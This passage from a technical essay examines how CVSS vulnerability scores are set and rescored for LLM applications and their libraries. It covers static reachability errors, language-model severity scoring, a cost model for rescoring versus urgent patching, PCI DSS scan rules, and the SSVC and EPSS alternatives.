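The opposite mistake, marking code as unreachable when it can run, is more dangerous. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested a reachability tool built on Joern, a program that maps the calls in source code without running it. The tool marked 123 of the 134 functions in asciinema, a Python terminal recorder, as unreachable, but 113 of those 123 ran when the researchers executed the program. In Sublist3r, another Python program, 19 of the 24 functions marked as unreachable ran.

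They chose these two programs partly because Joern's map disagreed with one other researchers had made by hand, so the error rates are weak evidence about Python programs in general. They also tested the applications' own functions, not vulnerable functions in libraries. The cause of the errors is more informative than the rate. asciinema stores the code for each command in a variable and calls it later, and Joern didn't connect the call to the code. Four missing connections accounted for 50 of the 113 wrong verdicts.

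An agent that picks a tool at run time works similarly, so an analysis tool's "not reachable" verdict is particularly weak evidence for agents. When Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski changed doubtful verdicts to "unknown", they caught 62 of asciinema's 113 errors but none of the five that concerned possible security flaws. Before publishing a 0, a maker should also inspect how the application selects functions and run it while recording which code executes, though this can only disprove a 0.

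Scanners can also miss components. Some Python packages include compiled libraries written in other languages, and a list of Python packages may not show those libraries. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) identified 39 packages that included a vulnerable compiled library and had Python code that could reach the flawed function.

The largest count covers only which dependency versions a package allows. *PyPitfall* (Mahon and Hou, 2025) examined 378,573 packages on PyPI, the main Python package repository. Of these, 4,655 (1.2 percent) required a dependency version with a known vulnerability, and 141,044 (37 percent) permitted one. Many in the second group would install a safe version in practice, and the study didn't test whether any of them used the vulnerable code.

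None of these studies traced an attacker's data through a model and into a flawed function, although that step often determines the flaw's score in LLM applications.

### Automated scoring

Tools that analyze the surrounding code could do part of this work. In *CoSA*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one that predicts a flaw's version 3 metrics from its repository. The tool selects code near the vulnerable function. A language model then summarizes evidence of how an attacker gets in, drawn from the functions that call the vulnerable one, and evidence of the harm, drawn from the functions that the vulnerable one calls. A smaller trained model converts these summaries into metric values.

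One of their examples shows why the callers matter. CVE-2020-21050 is a flaw in a function that decodes GIF images in the libsixel library. A function further up the call chain has an option to skip certificate checks, which suggests that the library can download images and supports the network value in the NVD's vector. The decoding function alone might suggest a local attack, because it only processes bytes in memory.

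CoSA chose the right severity band 47.22 percent of the time, compared with 41.27 percent for the best model that saw only the vulnerable function. The difference is about six percentage points. Jiang and colleagues describe it as a 14.4 percent improvement, which is a relative figure. The published percentages are consistent with 252 predictions in total, in which case CoSA got about 15 more right.

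Accuracy on the attack vector fell from 73.41 to 67.86 percent. This is a serious weakness for rescoring, because the attack vector is often one of the values being reconsidered. Jiang and colleagues leave deployment files and build settings for future work, although those files often show whether a service accepts connections from a network. They also trained and tested CoSA on scores from the NVD, so it learned to predict a flaw's general score, and nobody has shown that it can produce a score for one product.

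Language models often misjudge severity when given a full written report. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine-learning software. For each report, the vendor and the researcher who found the flaw had agreed on a vector. With the best prompts, models chose the right severity band for 49.58 percent of the reports. Always answering "medium" would have been right for 39.17 percent. Further training raised the best result to 56.25 percent, but Feng, Li and Zhang chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

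The models mostly erred upwards. Depending on the model and prompt, they gave 45 to 91 percent of the reports too high a score. When the prompt included an example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and found three habits behind the errors:

- Models scored harm that a report only said could happen. In one case an attacker could overwrite files, and every model that gave a usable rating also recorded a high confidentiality impact, although the flaw disclosed nothing.
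- They treated severe damage as a change of scope, even when it crossed no security boundary.
- They assumed the worst when information was missing.

Feng and colleagues count the third habit as an error, but FIRST's library rule requires something close to it. Someone rescoring a product should instead find out the missing fact. Because the right approach depends on what is being scored, a model needs instructions that specify whether it is scoring the library or the product.

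Most of the models in the study, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old. The researchers also tried a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. One described a website that let people change an account's email address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could take over the account, a claim that wasn't in the report, and scored the flaw 6.1. After the researchers reorganised the report to separate the observed effects from the claimed consequences, the model scored the flaw 4.2.

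Their format has separate fields for whose authority the component runs under, who controls the input, what conditions the attack needs, what the attacker gains and which facts are missing. The rescoring procedure collects similar facts, so a maker could use the same fields to brief a model or a human scorer. Four examples can't show whether the format improves accuracy, especially as Huntr and the NVD had published different scores for three of the four flaws.

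For now, a language model is better suited to finding possible callers and data sources for a person to check than to setting the final values. It shouldn't calculate the score either. Two of the models in the study gave 9.8 for a vector that scores 10.0.

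## Choosing which score should drive the response

Neither scanners nor language models can yet rescore a flaw reliably on their own, so rescoring takes people's time. An organisation could skip rescoring and use the library's base score to set how urgently it patches every affected application, or it could rescore first and patch urgently only where an attacker can reach the flaw.

### The case for the shared score

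The base score is often available as soon as a flaw becomes public. JFrog published its base score of 9.8 for LMCache with the disclosure, so operators could start upgrading that day. Information about particular products tends to come later. vLLM's own CVE record for BadHost appeared a month after Starlette's fix, so an operator who waited for it would have responded a month late.

A shared score is also easy to use. A scanner can look it up, and an auditor can hold two companies to the same number. Scorers disagree too often for that number to be precise, but everyone who relies on the record starts from the same assumption.

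Operators can't lower the base score either, but their own adjustments can produce a much lower final score. In an example from FIRST, a flaw scores 9.3 under version 4.0. A firewall, an intrusion prevention system, a restriction to administrators and a service that screens documents together lower the score to 5.4. If nobody has reported an exploit, it falls to 2.0, which moves the flaw from critical to low. Each change may be justified, but FIRST doesn't specify how much a given control should count, and leaves that to the organisation and perhaps its auditor. A team with a long backlog has an obvious reason to credit its controls generously. FIRST recommends validating controls before changing any metric, and suggests that managers might sign off on the change.

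Strong shared scores matter most to people worried about users who can't analyse their own exposure. OSTIF and SecWest complained about Starlette's 6.5 because of the harm to downstream applications, and their complaint matters only if the shared score prompts people to act. Without a strong shared score, a small company that bought a chatbot and has nobody who can trace its function calls would have to guess its exposure.

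### The case for rescoring

FIRST tells organisations to go beyond the base score and says that relying on it alone can lead them to prioritise poorly. The guide's contributors report "significant efficiency gains" from environmental scoring but give no figures.

Limited capacity is a better argument. In *Prioritizing patching*, an article for the security company Sophos, Wixey cites research that found the median organisation can fix 15 percent of its open vulnerabilities in a month. A fifth of the advisories in Shifat and colleagues' sample were critical, so an organisation with a similar backlog couldn't fix even those within a month. It would have to choose among them, and the base scores are too close together to help much.

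Base scores are also poor predictors of attacks. Wixey describes a 2023 analysis by Howland of more than 28,000 vulnerabilities, in which attackers were most likely to have weaponised flaws that scored 7. Flaws that scored 10 were less likely to have exploits than those that scored 8 or 9. The analysis doesn't show that environmental scores would predict attacks better. Rescoring has the narrower use of finding the applications where an attack can't succeed.

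Some maintainers have a different reason for wanting the judgment made downstream. Trylesinski blamed the BadHost problem on how people built their applications, and Stenberg thinks nobody can score curl without knowing how people use it. FIRST names curl, Debian and Canonical as suppliers that don't provide their own CVSS vectors. The maintainers have a point about context, but their users still need a starting point, and if the maintainer doesn't provide a vector, users will often start from an outsider's.

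Product makers can take a middle position. Red Hat tells customers they can adopt its assessment as it stands or add facts about their own environment and use. This division of work makes sense for framework flaws because the maker can inspect the code once on behalf of all customers.

### When rescoring pays for itself

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that urgently patching one application costs *c* hours, and that rescoring it costs *r*. A share *p* of the applications is exposed to the flaw. Rescoring misses a share *e* of the exposed ones, and each miss causes an average loss of *L* hours. The average cost per application is then:

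```
Patch everything urgently:   c
Rescore first:               r + p(1 − e)c + epL
```

The second line adds the cost of the analysis, the cost of patching the exposed applications that the analysis finds, and the losses from those it misses. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any study. With *c* = 4, *r* = 1, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 400, patching everything costs 4 hours per application. Rescoring costs 3.18 hours if it misses 10 percent of the exposed applications:

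```
1 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × 0.05 × 400) = 1 + 0.18 + 2.00 = 3.18
```

At a miss rate of 20 percent, the cost rises to 5.16 hours and patching everything is cheaper. The two policies cost the same when:

```
e = (c(1 − p) − r) ÷ (p(L − c)) = 2.8 ÷ 19.8 ≈ 0.14
```

Rescoring is therefore worthwhile here only if it finds at least 86 percent of the exposed applications. The required accuracy changes sharply with the share that is exposed:

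| Share of applications exposed | Cost of rescoring at a 10% miss rate | Miss rate at which both policies cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.44 hours | 75% |
| 5% | 3.18 hours | 14% |
| 20% | 9.72 hours | 2.8% |
| 50% | 22.80 hours | 0.5% |

If half the applications are exposed, almost no analysis is good enough to justify leaving some unpatched, so the organisation should patch them all. A flaw in a rarely used LangChain function is a better candidate for rescoring than one in a server that every installation exposes. If the upgrade and the analysis each take an hour, rescoring can't save any time.

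A maker can spread the time spent on analysis over its customers. If it spends 20 hours on a product that 200 operators use, *r* falls from 1 hour to 0.1. But rescoring still comes to 4.26 hours at a 20 percent miss rate, so the time saved on analysis doesn't make up for poor accuracy. A wrong score of 0 from the maker would also mislead all 200 operators at once.

The calculation leaves out several things:

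- **False alarms.** It assumes that rescoring never marks a safe application as exposed. Zhou and colleagues' check of function calls left about 38 percent of false alarms in place. At that rate, unnecessary patches would add about 1.45 hours per application, raising the 3.18 to 4.63.
- **Time.** Attackers may strike while the analysis is under way, and keeping a score of 0 up to date takes further work.
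- **Uneven losses.** An average of 400 hours could describe many small incidents or one that closes the company. An organisation that couldn't survive the worst case should accept fewer misses than the average suggests.
- **Patching problems.** Urgent updates can break applications, and sometimes no patch exists. Applications that skip the urgent update usually still need an ordinary one later.

Nobody has measured *e* for LLM applications. It may not be low, since one tool wrongly marked most of asciinema's functions as unreachable. An organisation can estimate its own rate by having a second person rescore a sample of the applications the first person cleared, though both may overlook the same thing.

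### What payment-card rules accept

An organisation may not be free to choose, because some rules and contracts attach duties to a CVSS score. The best-known example is the threshold of 4.0 in the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. FIRST describes it as covering all of a merchant's systems, but in version 4.0.1 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) it applies only to external scans, which test systems from the internet. For internal systems, each company ranks vulnerabilities itself:

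| | Internal systems | Internet-facing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who scans them | Qualified staff or an outside specialist | A scanning company that the council has approved |
| What decides the result | The company's own risk ranking | Any flaw scoring 4.0 or more normally fails |
| Whether a lower rescore counts | Yes, if the company can support it | Only if the scanning company accepts it |

In *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS*, a presentation for the council, Young draws the same distinction between the risk the company assigns and the external pass mark.

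The PCI Security Standards Council states in *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities* that companies don't have to accept outside rankings. A company could therefore give a LangChain flaw with a base score of 9.8 a low rank if its application never calls the faulty function. It would still have to deal with the flaw, but could do so by disabling the feature or adding another control. If a company ranks a vulnerability on an internal system as critical, it must install the patch within one month of the patch's release. It sets its own deadlines for the rest, and the council gives 60 days for high-risk flaws and 90 days for others as an example.

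The council also warns that several low or medium vulnerabilities on one system can together pose a critical risk. A company that rescores flaws one at a time could miss a combination like BadHost and the LiteLLM flaw.

Companies have less discretion with external scans. They need a passing scan at least every three months and can't substitute their own method. TrustedSec's *PCI DSS Vulnerability Management* takes the strict view that companies must address every external flaw scoring 4.0 or higher, whatever they think of the risk. But the PCI Security Standards Council (2017) allows approved scanning companies to lower a ranking if they confirm that the risk is lower in a particular environment. To do so, they must examine the customer's own systems and controls, and may not rely on general trends.

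These positions are compatible because a company can't pass by lowering the score itself, but it can give the scanning company evidence and ask for a different result. The council's answer predates version 4.0.1, though Tenable describes a similar process for its scanner, in which a certified engineer accepts or rejects each dispute. Customers can argue that the scanner made a mistake or that other controls reduce the risk. This partly solves the problem of operators' optimism, because someone outside the company has to agree.

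Most partial reductions in score don't change the external scan's result. LangChain's file-reading flaw scored 5.3 even in a container with only harmless files, and that would still fail. The support chatbot's score of 0 would pass. An external scan may not detect a library inside an application, so this rule probably matters more for exposed model servers than for libraries such as LangChain.

The score doesn't decide every case. The PCI Security Standards Council tells scanning companies not to fail a denial-of-service flaw that has no impact on confidentiality or integrity. A crash that scores 7.5 can therefore pass, while a small leak that scores 5.3 fails. Praetorian's *PCI ASV CVSS Scoring Engine and Pass/Fail Gate* also lists nine classes of vulnerability that fail regardless of their score.

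The external rule also depends on whose base score the scanner uses. Praetorian describes a fixed order, starting with the NVD's version 3.1, 3.0 and 2.0 scores and ending with the scanning company's own version 3.1 score. Qualys' *PCI Pass/Fail Criteria* also starts with NIST's version 3.1 score. Neither mentions the CNA's score or version 4.0. NIST no longer routinely adds its own scores, and Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* notes that nobody knows how quickly NIST will handle requests for them. For a new framework flaw, the scanning company may therefore have to choose which deployment to assume, unless it accepts a CNA's score displayed in the NVD. Two scanning companies could then disagree about whether the same flaw fails.

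### Methods that don't rest on one severity number

Some methods start with the decision an organisation has to make. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree, a fixed series of questions that leads to an action. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC created it, and CISA has its own version. CISA's tree covers whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, whether they gain partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and the public. The outcomes are "track", "track*", "attend" and "act". "Track" means to fix the flaw on the ordinary schedule, "track*" adds closer monitoring, and "act" means to fix it as soon as possible.

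CISA's assessments of the Starlette flaw answer three of these questions. In May, CISA recorded no exploitation, an attack that couldn't be automated and partial impact. Those answers lead to "track" for any organisation. By 3 September, attackers were exploiting the flaw and CISA considered the attack automatable, which leads to "attend" or "act", depending on the mission. The SSVC decision changed, while GitHub's base score, which isn't meant to reflect such changes, stayed at 6.5.

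Anyone using SSVC still has to examine the application. Someone assessing a library's technical impact has to decide what the attacker gains, and CISA can't know whether a particular product calls the faulty function. CERT/CC's tree for operators includes system exposure as an input, so an operator who knows how exposed the system is can use that without converting it into a CVSS metric. SSVC's outcomes are also easier to explain to a manager than the difference between CVSS scores of 8.2 and 9.3.

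The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. It uses data on past attacks and updates its estimates daily. Wixey reports that the creators of EPSS found a weaker correlation between its estimates and CVSS scores than they expected, so EPSS can add information that severity scores don't provide.

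That information helps most with *L*, the average loss from a miss. Suppose the 400 hours in the calculation represent a 10 percent chance of an attack that would lose 4,000 hours. If the chance falls to 1 percent, *L* falls to 40 hours. Rescoring then averages 1.56 hours per application at a 20 percent miss rate. Leaving every application for its ordinary update averages 2 hours (0.05 × 40), half as much as patching everything urgently. When exploitation is unlikely, both waiting and rescoring can be better than an emergency response.

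EPSS has three weaknesses here. It may have little evidence to draw on when a framework flaw first appears, which is when operators have to choose. Its estimate also covers attacks anywhere, so a high probability could reflect attacks on one popular product and be irrelevant to another that never calls the flawed function. Finally, it has no estimate for the jailbreaks that CERT/CC published without CVE IDs, because it covers only flaws that have them.

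Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs, but an organisation shouldn't ignore the rest until attacks begin. CISA added BadHost to its catalogue more than three months after the fix was available, and an operator who waited for that entry would have left an exposed server vulnerable all summer. The catalogue is still a useful trigger for speeding up work, because the BadHost entry set a two-week deadline for a flaw that many companies would have treated as medium severity.

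For LLM applications, it may be better to assess the whole system than any single flaw. AIVSS partly does this by considering what an agent can do, but it still starts with one flaw's CVSS score. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) starts with the attacker's goals. It models a healthcare assistant that can use patients' records and outside tools, and considers attackers who want to interfere with medical procedures, leak records or make the service unavailable.

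Nagaraja and Bahsi drew an attack-defence tree for each goal, showing the steps that lead to it and the controls that could make a step harder. In a simplified example, an attacker who wants to leak records first has to gain control of the channel that carries prompts, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and can then inject a prompt. Each step gets exploitability values from CVSS 3.1, and rules for combining steps give a result for the whole path. They take the impact from the attacker's goal instead of assigning one to each step, so a minor flaw can belong to a path with a severe outcome, much as BadHost did in the LiteLLM chain.

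They represent a defence as a change to the CVSS metrics for one step, then recalculate the path and compare the improvement with the defence's cost. In their case study, many threats converged on a few main paths with shared weak points. If that holds elsewhere, restricting one tool or securing one connection could do more than fixing several flaws separately. They also cite Bahar and Wazan, who found that CVSS 3.1 scores vary too little to distinguish individual attacks on language models. That finding is consistent with nearly every general model scoring 9.8.

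The evidence comes from one healthcare case study, and the researchers had to assume metric values where no CVE existed. The method also relies on CVSS metrics, which scorers disagree about. Drawing the trees takes far more work than looking up a score, so the method is better suited to decisions about a system's design than to the response on the first day after a disclosure. But an organisation that already has the trees can quickly check whether a new flaw opens a path to something important.

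### A working rule for each party

The library's base score should set the initial deadline, and a rescore backed by evidence should be able to change it. An unfinished analysis shouldn't extend the deadline. If nobody has established by then whether an application is exposed, the organisation should patch it as though it were.

A maintainer should publish one base score for the reasonable worst case, and state which deployment it assumes and which uses are safe. Lowering the score to spare users an upgrade would hide the flaw from those who need to act. It's better to make upgrading easier by releasing the fix separately from new features and adding it to older versions that people still use. That reduces *c* for everyone and leaves fewer applications that need rescoring.

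A product maker should find out quickly whether its product calls the flawed function, then publish either its own vector or a statement that the product isn't affected. If upgrading is easier than the analysis, it should patch without rescoring. It should have a second person check the evidence before publishing a score of 0. If it can't finish the analysis in time, it should tell customers to use the library's score for now.

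An operator should start with the maker's score if one exists and the library's score otherwise. The operator should install the patch if it is easy to install or attackers are exploiting the flaw. Rescoring is most useful when patching the remaining applications would be expensive and few of them are likely to be exposed. Any reduction in the score should rest on a tested control, and someone who isn't responsible for the backlog should approve it. The operator should keep the evidence, since an auditor or scanning company may ask for it. Applications with a low rescore can wait for their next ordinary update, unless an attack or a change to the application prompts another review.
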